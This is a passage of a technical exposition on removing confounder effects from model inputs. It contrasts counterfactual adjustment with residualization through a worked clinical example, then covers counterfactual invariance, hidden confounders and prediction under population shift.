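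Some imaging researchers avoided this problem long before Chaibub Neto's papers. In *Age Correction in Dementia*, Dukart, Schroeter and Mueller (2011) wanted to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people, but both ageing and the disease reduce grey matter. They estimated the effect of age in the healthy group only, then subtracted it from everyone's scans. *The Effect of Age Correction on Multivariate Classification in Alzheimer's Disease* explains that a regression fitted to patients might remove changes caused by the disease. Because nobody in the healthy group has the disease, regressing on age in that group estimates θ alone in the linear model, and subtracting the estimated age effect gives X_c in large samples.

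Dukart and colleagues tested this on 80 patients and 79 healthy people. Accuracy was 83.0 per cent with uncorrected scans and higher with corrected ones. The two groups had almost the same average age, so the gain probably came from removing variation that acted as noise, and the test provides little evidence about strong confounding. The method also needs a group of people who share the same outcome, which a clinic with a continuous severity score doesn't have. Snoek and colleagues leave it out of their comparison because it allows some signal related to the confounder to remain, so it can't be used to determine which source of information a model uses.

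The same difficulty arises when researchers combine scans from several sites. ComBat, a method for removing site differences, treats all variation that sites don't share as unwanted. If one site scanned mostly patients and another mostly healthy people, this includes variation due to the disease. *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2024) notes that researchers often add the diagnosis to ComBat's regression to protect this variation. They then need the diagnosis to process new scans, but the diagnosis is what the model is supposed to predict. Chaibub Neto's adjustment avoids this problem because it subtracts only θ̂A from a new patient's score.

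### Several confounders and several inputs

With several confounders, A is a vector with covariance matrix Σ, and φ is a row of coefficients for their effects on the outcome. With several inputs, γ is a column of the outcome's effects on them, and Θ is a matrix of the confounders' direct effects. Chaibub Neto proves that in large samples, with every variable scaled to variance 1,

Cov(X, Y) = γ + ΘΣφᵀ

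Cov(X_c, Y) = γ

Cov(X_r, Y) = γ(1 − φΣφᵀ)

The term φΣφᵀ is the share of the outcome's variance that the confounders jointly explain, the R² of a regression of Y on A. It lies between 0 and 1, so for every input j

|Cov(X_c,j, Y)| ≥ |Cov(X_r,j, Y)|

This inequality holds even if the true equations are not linear. The coefficients then describe the best linear approximation.

Residualization shrinks every input's covariance with the outcome by the same proportion. The clinic's fatigue score has a covariance of 0.35 with severity after the counterfactual adjustment and 0.35 × 0.64 = 0.22 after residualization. The loss grows with every confounder that helps predict the outcome, even if it barely affects the inputs directly. A researcher who adds more confounders to be safe may therefore remove much of the disease signal.

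The covariances don't settle which input predicts better, because residualization also reduces the input's variance. Chaibub Neto therefore compares the errors directly. With one input, one confounder and noise of variance σ², they are

Error with X_c = 1 − γ² / (σ² + γ²)

Error with X_r = 1 − γ²(1 − φ²)² / (σ² + γ²(1 − φ²))

Dividing the numerator and denominator of the second fraction by (1 − φ²)² gives a numerator of γ² and a denominator of σ²/(1 − φ²)² + γ²/(1 − φ²). This denominator is at least σ² + γ², so the residual's error can't be lower than the counterfactual input's.

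For two inputs, let the noise terms have variances σ₁₁ and σ₂₂ and covariance σ₁₂, and write

N = σ₁₁γ₂² + σ₂₂γ₁² − 2γ₁γ₂σ₁₂

D = σ₁₁σ₂₂ − σ₁₂²

The errors then have the same form, with N in place of γ² and D in place of σ²:

Error with X_c = 1 − N / (D + N)

Error with X_r = 1 − N(1 − φ²)² / (D + N(1 − φ²))

Chaibub Neto stops there because the algebra becomes too heavy, and conjectures that the ordering holds for any number of inputs. For mean squared error, a standard identity for inverse matrices, the Sherman–Morrison formula, confirms this. Let Ω be the covariance matrix of the inputs' noise, let s = γᵀΩ⁻¹γ measure the strength of the disease signal relative to that noise, and let k = 1 − φΣφᵀ. Then

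Error with X_c = 1 / (1 + s)

Error with X_r = 1 − k²s / (1 + ks)

The second error is at least as large as the first because k is at most 1. Setting s to γ²/σ² or to N/D recovers the formulas for one and two inputs. The argument doesn't cover his similar conjecture about classification accuracy.

According to the general formulas, as the clinic records more symptoms and s grows, the error with counterfactual inputs approaches 0, but the error with residuals approaches 1 − k, the share of severity that age explains. At the clinic, s is 0.71 and 1 − k is 0.36. If better measurements raised s to 10, the error would be 0.09 with counterfactual inputs and 0.45 with residuals. The error with residuals cannot fall below 0.36 however many symptoms the clinic adds, because the residuals contain no information about the part of severity that goes with age.

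### Simulations

Chaibub Neto tested the ordering on simulated data with two inputs and two confounders. He ran four experiments, with a continuous or binary outcome and with correct or wrong regression equations. Each experiment had 1,000 replications, with new coefficients drawn for each one. For the continuous outcome, each replication had 10,000 training cases and 10,000 test cases from the same population.

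The continuous simulation generated data from squares of the confounders and the outcome to make the regression equations wrong. In the binary simulation, the inputs depended only on products of the outcome and the confounders. The adjustments still used ordinary linear regressions without these terms.

In every replication of all four experiments, the counterfactual inputs predicted at least as well as the residuals, as measured by mean squared error for the continuous outcome and accuracy for the binary one. The result is more convincing because the residualization was fitted to the training and test inputs together, whereas the counterfactual adjustment used only the training data.

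The results from the experiments with wrong equations warrant more caution because, in the continuous case, the counterfactual inputs often still contained some confounding. All the simulated effects were positive, so any remaining confounding would have improved the predictions. When both adjustments were repeated with flexible curves instead of straight lines, most of this confounding was removed, and the counterfactual inputs still did better. None of these experiments changed the association between confounder and outcome. Such a change would also make the residual's error unstable.

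### Unrelated to age overall, or among equally sick patients

X_r is uncorrelated with age across all the clinic's patients, whereas X_c is uncorrelated with age among patients of equal severity. When age and severity are associated and the disease affects the score, an input can't have both properties without losing the disease signal.

Rewriting the residual in terms of actual severity makes the difference clearer:

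X_r = γY − γφA + W = 0.5Y − 0.3A + W

If two patients are equally sick but one standard deviation apart in age, the older patient's raw score is on average 0.4 higher and the residual 0.3 lower. Residualization therefore changes age's direct effect from 0.4 to −0.3. The residual is uncorrelated with age overall only because this negative effect cancels the positive path through the disease, 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

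The partial correlation measures the association that remains when severity is held fixed. The residual's correlation with severity is 0.32/√0.51, or 0.45, so its partial correlation with age is

(0 − 0.45 × 0.6) / √((1 − 0.45²)(1 − 0.6²)) = −0.38

The counterfactual score is 0.5Y + W, so it does not depend on age once severity is fixed. Its overall covariance of 0.30 with age therefore comes entirely from the disease.

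Chaibub Neto points out that the pattern in the residual X_r doesn't fit any graph in which disease causes symptoms. X_r and A are unrelated overall but related when Y is fixed, so they look like separate causes of Y (X_r → Y ← A). An analyst who inferred the causal graph from residualized data could get the arrow between disease and symptom backwards.

The training records can't be used to determine which adjustment is right. Least squares makes residuals uncorrelated with every explanatory variable in the regression, so each adjustment produces its own pattern of zero correlations, whatever the true causal graph is.

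The choice matters if the clinic treats patients in order of predicted severity. Patients one standard deviation older than average have an average severity of 0.60. For this group, the average prediction is 0.52 from raw scores, 0.25 from counterfactual scores and 0 from residuals. With residuals, the clinic would consider these patients no sicker than anyone else. Counterfactual scores also underestimate the group's severity, because the model can't use age as evidence of disease. However, they give equally sick patients the same average prediction at every age.

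### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, show that the direction of the task determines which kind of independence a predictor needs. They write X(z) for the input that would have appeared if a variable Z had taken the value z. They call a predictor f counterfactually invariant when a different value of Z would never change its output:

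f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

Nobody can observe both versions of the same case, so they work out what invariance implies for ordinary data:

| Task | Source of the association between Z and Y | Predictions must be independent of Z |
|---|---|---|
| Anticausal | Common cause or selection | Given Y |
| Causal | Common cause, without selection | Overall |
| Causal | Selection, without a common cause | Given Y |

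The last row also requires that, once Z is known, the part of the input that Z doesn't affect contains all the input's information about the outcome.

In the anticausal example, a model predicts a film's star rating from the text of a review, and Z is the film's genre. The reviewer's opinion produces the text, so predictions should be independent of genre among reviews with the same rating. In the causal example, a model predicts whether readers will find a product review helpful, and Z is the review's sentiment. If book buyers write more cheerful reviews and also click "helpful" more often, predictions should be independent of sentiment overall.

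This supports using X_c for diagnosis, but it assumes the paper's anticausal graph, in which Z doesn't cause Y. The clinic fits this graph if referral habits created the association between age and severity. If age itself makes the disease worse, changing a patient's age would also change the disease, and a prediction unaffected by that change would have to be independent of age overall, like one based on the residual.

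*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) gives a more general rule that covers both cases. An invariant prediction is independent of Z given any set of variables that is valid to adjust for when estimating Z's effect on the prediction. Severity is valid to adjust for if it is associated with age only through selection, but not if it lies on a causal path from age to the score. When age causes severity, X_c is invariant only to age's direct effect on the score with the disease held fixed, which is the invariance a diagnosis needs.

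Veitch and colleagues tested their theory on clothing reviews using BERT, a language model. During training, they penalized differences in the model's predictions between values of Z, either overall or separately for each rating Y. In one anticausal test, they altered the words "the" and "a" according to a random Z that was associated with the rating, then switched the alterations to see whether predictions changed. Only 1.4 per cent of predictions changed when they applied the penalty separately for each rating. With the overall penalty, at least 2.8 per cent changed, and making that penalty strong enough to work greatly reduced accuracy.

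In another anticausal test, the model predicted a product's category while Z was the review's sentiment. The overall penalty made the model more sensitive to swapping positive and negative adjectives. These experiments didn't use residuals, so they don't measure the harm from residualization. But the overall penalty enforces the kind of independence that residualization aims for, which was the wrong kind for these tasks.

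Other researchers train neural networks to make predictions that are independent of the confounder given the outcome. *DISCO* (2025) proves that such predictions are free of the indirect and spurious effects it defines. Tan and colleagues show that this property helps when populations change, because the distribution of predictions then depends only on how the model performs at each outcome and how common each outcome is, not on the association between confounder and outcome.

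Independence is weaker than invariance. Suppose a model gives a positive result to half the men and half the women. The data would be the same whether sex had no effect on anyone's result or changing a person's sex reversed the result in every case. Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independence conditions limits how many predictions would change.

The clinic's adjustment therefore depends on its equation for the score, in which one standard deviation of age adds 0.4 for every patient. Suppose a standard deviation of age actually added 0.8 for a random half of patients and nothing for the rest. The regression would still estimate 0.4, and the adjusted score would have a partial correlation of zero with age. But the adjustment would remove too little of age's effect from half the patients' scores and too much from the others'.

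### When to use residuals

Residuals are the better choice when the question is about differences that age doesn't explain. In *The role of age in the relationship between brain structure and cognition*, Griffin, Gohil and colleagues (2026) looked for associations between brain structure and cognitive ability that didn't simply reflect both changing with age. They studied 25,170 people in UK Biobank, a large British health database, and regressed age and many other variables out of both the cognitive scores and 1,439 brain measurements.

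At the clinic, regressing age out of the outcome as well would change the target from severity, Y, to severity relative to age, U. The residual explains 31 per cent of the variance in U and the counterfactual score only 27 per cent, so the ranking reverses. X_c still reflects the part of severity that varies with age, which is noise when predicting U.

Such a change of target can greatly alter a study's results. In *Reliability and predictability of phenotype information from functional connectivity*, the correlation between predicted and actual muscle strength fell from 0.6 to 0.1 when the researchers regressed age and sex out of the strength scores. The scans had probably given the model more information about participants' sex than about how strong they were for their sex. The second figure is the relevant one for a researcher studying how the brain relates to strength, but not for someone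 who only needs to estimate strength.

Independence from the confounder overall can also be the right requirement when the recorded outcome is biased. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, consider models that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Courts have records only of crimes that were reported and prosecuted. If race affects the chance of prosecution but not the chance of committing a crime, people with the same recorded outcome may have behaved differently, so comparing them isn't a fair test. A predictor is counterfactually fair if changing a person's race would not change the prediction. Under these assumptions, that holds exactly when predictions are independent of race overall, a condition called demographic parity.

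Anthis and Veitch show that if the outcome is accurate but selection into the data depends on both outcome and race, fairness requires predictions to be independent of race given the outcome, which is known as equalized odds. The clinic would face the measurement problem if age had no effect on the disease but doctors rated older patients as sicker than equally ill younger ones. X_c would then preserve the doctors' bias, because the adjustment treats recorded severity as accurate.

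Even when overall independence is the right goal, linear residualization guarantees only zero correlation. Love, von Polier and colleagues (2022) found that it can leak information that nonlinear models use.

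## When the adjusted inputs still predict the outcome

Counterfactual inputs keep more of the disease signal than residuals do, but this helps only if there is a signal to keep and the clinic can estimate age's effect correctly. The disease must affect the symptoms rather than result from them. The clinic must have recorded the confounders, and age and severity must not be too strongly correlated. The regression returns coefficients whether or not these conditions hold, so the clinic has to judge the conditions in other ways.

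### An effect to preserve

The covariance between X_c and severity is γ, the disease's effect on the symptom. If γ were zero, the clinic's equation would be X = 0.4A + noise. Older patients are sicker, so the raw score would still have a covariance of 0.24 with severity and would explain about 6 per cent of its variance. The counterfactual score would be only noise, and a model trained on it could do no better than predict the average severity for everyone. This is the correct result, because the raw score would predict severity only by being a noisy measure of age.

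With 100 patients, the estimate of γ would have a standard error of about 0.11. A weak effect could therefore easily appear in the training data where none exists, so the clinic should judge the adjusted scores on patients it kept out of training.

When a model has several inputs, an input can improve the prediction even if the disease doesn't affect it. Suppose the clinic also records how much coffee each patient drank before the test, and coffee accounts for 36 per cent of the noise in the score. The disease has no effect on coffee drinking, so coffee intake has no covariance with severity. But a model with both inputs can correct for coffee's contribution to the score, which lowers the prediction error from 0.58 to 0.47. An analyst who dropped every input with a γ of zero would lose this improvement.

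### Unmeasured confounders

Suppose smoking (H) makes the disease worse and also raises the symptom score directly, but the clinic hasn't recorded who smokes. Smoking is unrelated to age, and all variables again have variance 1:

Y = 0.6A + 0.4H + noise

X = 0.5Y + 0.4A + 0.3H + noise

The clinic can regress the score only on age and severity. Among equally sick patients, the older ones smoke less on average, because their age already accounts for some of their disease. Write κ for smoking's effect on severity and η for its direct effect on the score. The best linear estimate of a patient's smoking is then

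κ(Y − φA) / (1 − φ²)

Substituting this for H in the equation for X shows what the regression estimates in large samples:

Coefficient on age = θ − ηκφ/(1 − φ²) = 0.40 − 0.11 = 0.29

Coefficient on severity = γ + ηκ/(1 − φ²) = 0.50 + 0.19 = 0.69

The second coefficient is also the covariance between the adjusted score and severity. The raw covariance is 0.86, of which 0.36 is spurious, and the adjustment removes about half of the spurious part. Smoking accounts for only 0.12 of the spurious covariance that remains. The other 0.07 remains because the clinic subtracts 0.29 times age instead of 0.4 times age.

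In *On a Class of Bias-Amplifying Variables that Endanger Effect Estimates*, Pearl (2012) shows that adjusting for one variable in a study of a treatment multiplies the bias from a hidden confounder by 1/(1 − φ²). The treatment corresponds to severity here, and its outcome corresponds to the symptom score. The factor is 1.56 at the clinic, but it would be 5.3 if the correlation between age and severity were 0.9.

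Adjustment can therefore increase the bias. If smoking and age both raise the score, adjusting for age reduces the total bias only when θ is larger than ηκφ/(1 − φ²), which is 0.11 here. If age's direct effect were 0.05, the regression would give age a coefficient of −0.06. The clinic would then add 0.06 times age to every score instead of subtracting a multiple of age, and the covariance with severity would rise from 0.65 to 0.69. Adjustment can also increase the size of the bias when two confounders have opposite effects. If smoking lowered the score by 0.3, the raw score's spurious covariance would be only 0.12, because the contributions of age and smoking would partly cancel. Adjusting for age would change it to −0.19.

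Researchers disagree about how often this matters. Ding, VanderWeele and Robins (2017) extend the result beyond linear models in *Instrumental variables as bias amplifiers with general outcome and confounding*. *Causal Simulation Experiments* (2020) illustrates how adjusting for measured confounders can still increase bias, with an example in which ten measured variables account for 90 per cent of the variance in a hidden confounder. But according to *Simulation Experiments as a Causal Problem* (2023), the only large simulation study found little amplification except from instrumental variables, which affect the treatment but have no other connection to the outcome. At the clinic, age's direct effect of 0.4 is well above the threshold of 0.11. The danger comes from variables that predict severity well but barely affect the symptoms, such as which doctor referred the patient. Pearl recommends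 choosing variables by their importance for the outcome and not for the treatment, which at the clinic means by their effect on the symptom score.

Some unrecorded causes do no harm. Hearing loss comes with age and may affect how patients do on a test, but if it is linked to severity only through age, the coefficient on age includes its effect and the covariance with severity is still γ. Chaibub Neto acknowledges that if an unrecorded cause is associated with severity among patients of the same age, the regression can't identify the disease's effect and the adjusted predictions remain confounded.

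The records can't rule out a hidden confounder, because the clinic's three correlations would also fit a graph in which age has no direct effect on the score, the disease has an effect of 1.17, and a hidden confounder contributes −0.43 to the covariance. In that case, subtracting any multiple of age would be a mistake. *CAFE* (2026), which describes a method for predicting counterfactual outcomes, treats this as uncertainty that observational data can't resolve, because graphs that fit the data equally well can imply different counterfactuals. Only knowledge of the disease and how the clinic works can make one graph more plausible than another.

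### Errors in the records and selection on symptoms

A confounder may be recorded inaccurately, as self-reported drinking often is. If a fifth of the variance in the recorded confounder came from error, the clinic's regression would give it a coefficient of 0.29 instead of 0.4 and leave some of the confounding in place.

Error in the recorded severity has the opposite effect. If error made up a fifth of the variance in the severity records, the coefficient on age would rise to 0.48, because age would help predict the part of the disease not captured in the records. If the records contained no information about severity, the coefficient would reach 0.7, as it does with residualization. The advantage of counterfactual inputs over residuals therefore depends on how accurately the training data record the outcome.

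Selection that depends only on age and severity does not bias the regression coefficients, but clinics often admit people because of their symptoms. Suppose that all the variables were normally distributed before selection and that such admissions halve the variance of the score. The coefficients for age and severity then both shrink by about a quarter, and age's estimated effect is 0.30. A clinic that used this estimate to adjust unselected patients' scores would leave about a quarter of age's direct effect in those scores.

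### Age and severity in lockstep

The estimate of age's effect becomes less precise as age and severity become more closely correlated. Its variance is approximately

Var(θ̂) = σ² / (n(1 − φ²))

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the score, n is the number of patients, and 1 − φ² is the share of the variance in age that severity doesn't explain. Keeping the noise variance at 0.35 gives these figures:

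| Correlation of age and severity | Standard error with 100 patients | Patients needed to match the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.07 | 100 |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 178 |
| 0.90 | 0.14 | 337 |
| 0.95 | 0.19 | 656 |
| 0.98 | 0.30 | 1,616 |

When age and severity have a correlation of 0.98, 100 patients give about as much information on age's effect as four patients would if the two were unrelated. The adjusted score's covariance with severity should be 0.50. If the estimate of age's effect were one standard error too high, at 0.7, subtracting 0.7A would reduce that covariance to 0.21. If the estimate were one standard error too low, the covariance would be 0.79. About a third of samples would give an estimate that is off by at least one standard error in either direction.

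These errors are hard to detect in the training data. If the regression attributes too much of the score to age, it attributes too little to severity, so the fitted equation still predicts the training scores well. If the correlation between age and severity is exactly 1, every way of dividing the total effect between them fits equally well, and the regression has no unique solution.

A related requirement is overlap. When the confounder and outcome are categories, Veitch and colleagues require every value of the confounder in the data to occur with at least two outcomes. They use this condition, and the assumption that the confounder's association with the outcome is purely spurious, to prove that the best counterfactually invariant predictor also has the smallest worst-case error across the populations they consider. A linear regression can produce an estimate without overlap. If all the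 severe patients were over 65 and all the mild ones younger, the regression could still estimate age's effect from differences within each group, but there would be no data on older patients with mild disease to test whether the same straight line applied to them.

Adding more patients of the same kind improves the estimate only slowly. Looking for older people with mild disease and younger people with severe disease is more efficient. Dukart and colleagues' method avoids the problem by using a group of healthy people, who all have the same severity. If age affected healthy people's scores the same way it affected patients' scores, 100 healthy people with as wide a range of ages as the patients would give a standard error of about 0.06, however closely age and severity were linked among the patients.

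Two closely correlated confounders, such as age and years since retirement, cause less trouble. The regression may divide their joint effect between them inaccurately, but the clinic subtracts both terms, so most of the error cancels. This works for new patients only if the two confounders are related in the same way as in the data used to fit the regression.

### When the inputs cause the outcome

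Now suppose the clinic predicts later heart damage (Y) from blood pressure (X), and age affects both. High blood pressure causes heart damage, so this is a causal task. With all variances equal to 1, let

X = 0.6A + noise

Y = 0.5X + 0.4A + noise

Deleting age from the first equation gives a counterfactual blood pressure of X − 0.6A. A regression of blood pressure on age alone estimates the coefficient 0.6, so here the counterfactual input is the same as the regression residual.

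Including heart damage in the regression would be a mistake. The covariances are 0.6 for age and blood pressure, 0.7 for age and damage, and 0.74 for blood pressure and damage, so the coefficient on age would be

(0.6 − 0.7 × 0.74) / (1 − 0.7²) = 0.082 / 0.51 = 0.16

The clinic would subtract 0.16A and leave 0.44A in the input. Heart damage is a collider on the path X → Y ← A. Among patients with equal damage, the older ones tend to have had lower blood pressure than their age would suggest, because age also contributed to the damage in other ways. Comparing these patients therefore hides most of age's effect on blood pressure.

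Measuring accuracy would not reveal the mistake, because the wrongly adjusted input explains 47 per cent of the variance in heart damage, compared with 16 per cent for the residual. It explains more because it still contains most of the confounding.

Chaibub Neto treats causal tasks differently in the supplement to his 2020 paper on causality-aware predictions. He changes the outcome instead of the input, which in this example means replacing Y with Y − 0.4A. The covariance between blood pressure and the new outcome is 0.5, the effect he wants to preserve. He argues against changing the input because removing age's effect from it reduces the covariance to 0.5 × (1 − 0.6²) = 0.32. That is correct, but the variance of the input also falls, to 0.64, so the slope of damage on the residual is still 0.32/0.64 = 0.5. The residual therefore gives the right effect per unit of blood pressure, although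 it predicts less of the variation in damage.

He points out that his version cannot make stable predictions in a changed population, because computing the new outcome requires the actual outcome, which is what the clinic wants to predict for a new patient. One can still use the method on labelled validation data to find out how accurate a model would be without the confounder's influence.

The clinic may not need either adjustment for prediction. In this task, the equation for heart damage stays the same when the relation between age and blood pressure changes, so a model given both inputs can learn 0.5X + 0.4A and keep using it. Its error is 0.35, compared with 0.84 for the residual. In the diagnostic task, by contrast, a model given age as an extra input learns the old hospital's relation between age and severity. The advice to include age fails if selection or a hidden common cause produced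 the link between age and damage, because that link may change too. Veitch and colleagues point out that if a hidden common cause also alters how the input affects the outcome, it can be impossible to learn a predictor that works in a new population.

The original clinic's correlations would fit the diagnostic graph and a graph in which the symptom causes the disease equally well. If the symptom did cause the disease, the correct subtraction would be 0.7A.

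### Tasks with a disputed or mixed direction

The way the data were collected sometimes determines the causal direction between input and label. Veitch and colleagues use a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Annotators wrote the second sentence to fit a given label, so the label caused the text. Words such as "not" are much more common in the contradictions. A penalty that made predictions independent of these words given the label greatly improved accuracy on the worst-performing group of examples, but a penalty that made predictions independent of them overall gave no improvement.

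Other language tasks can be causal or anticausal, depending on how the data were collected. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (2021) classifies identifying a writer's intent as anticausal if the writer stated the intent before writing, and causal if other people read the text and labelled it. The paper also notes that researchers often combine datasets without regard to causal direction. For example, machine translation data mix both directions.

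The same paper classifies predicting a reviewer's sentiment from the text as anticausal, and *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) still gives this as a typical example. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024) dispute this classification in *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?*. Some reviewers may decide on a rating and then justify it, but others may list the good and bad points and base a rating on them, in which case the text causes the sentiment.

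To tell these reviewers apart, Lyu and colleagues scored the sentiment of every sentence from 1 to 5. They inferred that the text came first if the star rating was closer to the average of all the scores, and that the sentiment came first if it was closer to the average of the most extreme score and the last one. The second rule comes from psychological research showing that people's memories of an experience depend heavily on its most intense moment and its end. By this measure, the text came first in 56 per cent of 34,851 Yelp reviews, 54 per cent of 2,582 Amazon reviews and 39 per cent of 9,696 app reviews.

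These percentages are weak evidence about individual reviews. Nobody asked the reviewers how they chose their ratings, and the method assigns every review to one direction even if neither rule fits well. One of the paper's examples is a four-star restaurant review that ends with a friendly tip to ask for extra dipping sauce. The scoring model gave the tip 1.60, as if it were a complaint, and the method classified the review as one where the text came first. If the tip had scored a neutral 3, the classification would have reversed. Still, the study gives a good reason to doubt that all reviews have the same direction.

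Statistical tests for causal direction need their own assumptions. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) uses one equation for the hypothesis that the text causes the sentiment and another for the hypothesis that the sentiment causes the text. Each equation assumes that the noise in the effect is independent of the cause. If the equations are linear and the variables are normally distributed, the same data can satisfy both assumptions.

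It is better to record how each label came about. For medical images, Castro and colleagues suggest recording details such as whether the labels came from people or clinical tests and what instructions the annotators followed. An analyst can then separate a mixed dataset by causal direction and use the right regression for each part. If the information is missing, the analyst can at least compute both versions of the inputs and see how much the predictions differ.

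### When adjustment improves prediction

So far the confounder has strengthened the association between score and severity, so removing its effect has made predictions at home less accurate. A confounder can also mask the disease. Suppose older patients score 0.4 lower than equally sick younger ones, perhaps because they are less likely to report a symptom:

X = 0.5Y − 0.4A + noise of variance 0.35

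In older patients, the disease raises the score while age lowers it. The raw score's covariance with severity is 0.50 − 0.24 = 0.26, its variance is 0.52, and the prediction error is 0.87. Removing age's effect of −0.4A means adding 0.4A to the score, which restores the covariance to 0.50 and reduces the error to 0.58. If age's effect on the score were −1, sicker patients would have lower raw scores on average, even though the disease raises every patient's score.

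Chaibub Neto describes masking in terms of covariances. The adjustment strengthens the input's association with the outcome if |γ| is larger than |γ + θφ|. But the prediction error also depends on the input's variance, so adjustment can help even when it lowers the covariance. The next table uses an age effect of +0.4 again and varies the correlation between age and severity. Each model is trained and used in the same population.

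| Correlation of age and severity | Error with raw score | Error with counterfactual score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| −0.60 | 0.87 | 0.58 |

When age and severity are unrelated, age only adds noise to the score, so removing it helps. Removing it still helps when the two have a positive correlation below about 0.24.

Masking is a reason to account for age, but not by itself a reason to prefer counterfactual inputs, because a linear model given the raw score and age as separate inputs can do the subtraction itself. In the masked example, this model's error is 0.44, the same as when age raises the score.

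### Mediators and legitimate signal

Whether a mediator leaves any signal depends on which of the disease's effects the clinic wants to use. Suppose, leaving age aside, that a disease raises a pain score by 0.5, but doctors give sicker patients more of a painkiller (M):

M = 0.8Y + noise of variance 0.36

X = 0.5Y − 0.5M + noise of variance 0.35

The disease has a strong direct effect on pain (0.5), but the painkiller offsets most of it, leaving a total effect of 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.1. The recorded pain score therefore explains only 2 per cent of the variance in severity. With the painkiller's effect removed, the score explains 42 per cent.

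Ho (2025), in *Regression adjustment for causal inference*, gives the usual advice that researchers estimating a causal effect by regression should generally adjust for confounders but not for mediators or colliders. That advice suits a study of an exposure's total effect on an outcome, but a diagnosis may need only the direct effect, so the advice doesn't settle this choice. Veitch and colleagues leave the analyst to judge which associations are spurious in each application.

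Regressing out every available variable avoids deciding which ones to adjust for, but it can remove useful signal. *Indiscriminate adjustment for confounders is worse than you think* (Sinha and Raamana, 2025) criticises this practice and proposes measuring the confounding bias that remains after adjusting for each set of variables. Such measurements can show how much a model relies on a variable, but not whether that variable is a confounder or a mediator, because both can produce the same associations. *Variable selection for causal inference, prediction, and descriptive research* explains that data-driven selection does not account for causal structure or the order of events, so causal modelling has to rely on knowledge of the subject.

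Removing a mediator also requires more assumptions than keeping it. Chaibub Neto notes that unrecorded confounders can affect the relation between a mediator and an input. For instance, patients with low pain tolerance may ask for more painkillers and also report more pain. If low tolerance raised the dose by 0.4 and the pain score by 0.3, and the dose's variance were still 1, the regression would estimate the painkiller's effect as −0.17 instead of −0.50. The adjusted score would then have a covariance of 0.23 with severity instead of 0.50. If pain tolerance were unrelated to severity, the clinic could still estimate the total effect correctly, but that effect is only 0.1, which is almost too weak to use.

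## Adjusting new cases when the population changes

The clinic has so far adjusted scores in its own records, where it knows how ill each patient was. The model also has to work for patients whose severity nobody knows yet, perhaps at a hospital where age and severity are associated differently. For a new patient, Chaibub Neto subtracts the age term using the coefficient estimated from the training data:

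X_c,new = X_new − θ̂_train × A_new

The formula needs the patient's age but not their severity. Suppose a patient one standard deviation younger than average has a score of 0.8. The adjusted score is 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2, and multiplying it by the model's slope of 0.83 gives a predicted severity of 1.0. The model fitted to raw scores would predict 0.59.

The coefficient has to come from the old records. A new hospital that doesn't yet know its patients' severity can only regress the score on age, which gives a coefficient of 0.4 + 0.5r, where r is the local correlation between age and severity. Age also has to be measured on the training scale. If the new patients were one standard deviation older on average and the hospital measured age from its own mean, every adjusted score would be 0.4 too high and every predicted severity 0.33 too high.

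### Why cleaning the training data is not enough

Some researchers remove confounding only from the training data, hoping that a model that never learned the spurious association will be stable in any population. Chaibub Neto and colleagues show that this fails in anticausal tasks, because a prediction depends on the new patient's inputs as well as on the model.

Let b be the slope learned in training, and let every variable have mean 0. The expected squared error in the new population is

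E[(Y − bX)²] = Var(Y) + b²Var(X) − 2b × Cov(X, Y)

The variances and covariances are those of the new population. For raw scores, the equation X = γY + θA + W gives

Var(X) = γ²Var(Y) + θ²Var(A) + 2γθ × Cov(A, Y) + σ²

Cov(X, Y) = γVar(Y) + θ × Cov(A, Y)

Substituting these into the error and collecting the terms that contain Cov(A, Y) leaves

−2bθ(1 − bγ) × Cov(A, Y)

Cleaning the training data changes b, but the term disappears only if b = 0, θ = 0 or b = 1/γ. At the clinic, 1/γ is 2. A slope of 2 on raw scores would give a stable error of 2.04, which is twice the error from guessing the average.

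If the clinic subtracts θA from the new scores as well, Var(X_c) is γ²Var(Y) + σ² and Cov(X_c, Y) is γVar(Y). The error becomes

(1 − bγ)²Var(Y) + b²σ²

This contains neither Cov(A, Y) nor Var(A). Chaibub Neto and colleagues derive the same result for any number of inputs and confounders, where correlations among the confounders drop out too.

The error still depends on the variance and average of the outcome. At the clinic the error is 0.34 × Var(Y) + 0.24, so doubling the variance of severity raises it from 0.58 to 0.92. If the new patients were one standard deviation sicker on average, the average prediction would rise by only 0.42, and the error would grow by 0.34. The shift in the average is easy to correct if the equation for the score still holds, because dividing the average adjusted score by 0.5 estimates the new average severity.

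### The same model in three populations

The table gives the expected error when the clinic trains a model at a correlation of 0.6 and then uses it in populations with different correlations. All variances stay at 1. The last row instead gives the error of a model retrained with full knowledge of each population.

| Method | Correlation 0.6 | Correlation 0 | Correlation −0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
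| Training data adjusted, new scores raw | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Training data and new scores adjusted | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Residuals, re-estimated in each population | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Residuals, training coefficient | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Age added as an input | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.12 |
| Age added, model retrained for each population | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

In all three populations, adjusting only the training data is slightly worse than adjusting nothing. It raises the slope from 0.74 to 0.83, and the clinic then applies this steeper slope to scores that still include the effect of age. The example is unfavorable to the method, though, because with one input, training can change only the slope. With many inputs, adjusting the training data can also reduce the weight on inputs that mostly reflect age.

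Adding age as an input gives the lowest error in the original population and the highest at the third hospital, where the association between age and severity is reversed. There, the model does worse than predicting the average severity for everyone. The fitted model predicts 0.6A, the usual severity at that age in the original population, plus 0.63 times the residual. At the third hospital the usual severity is −0.6A, so the model's age term has the wrong sign.

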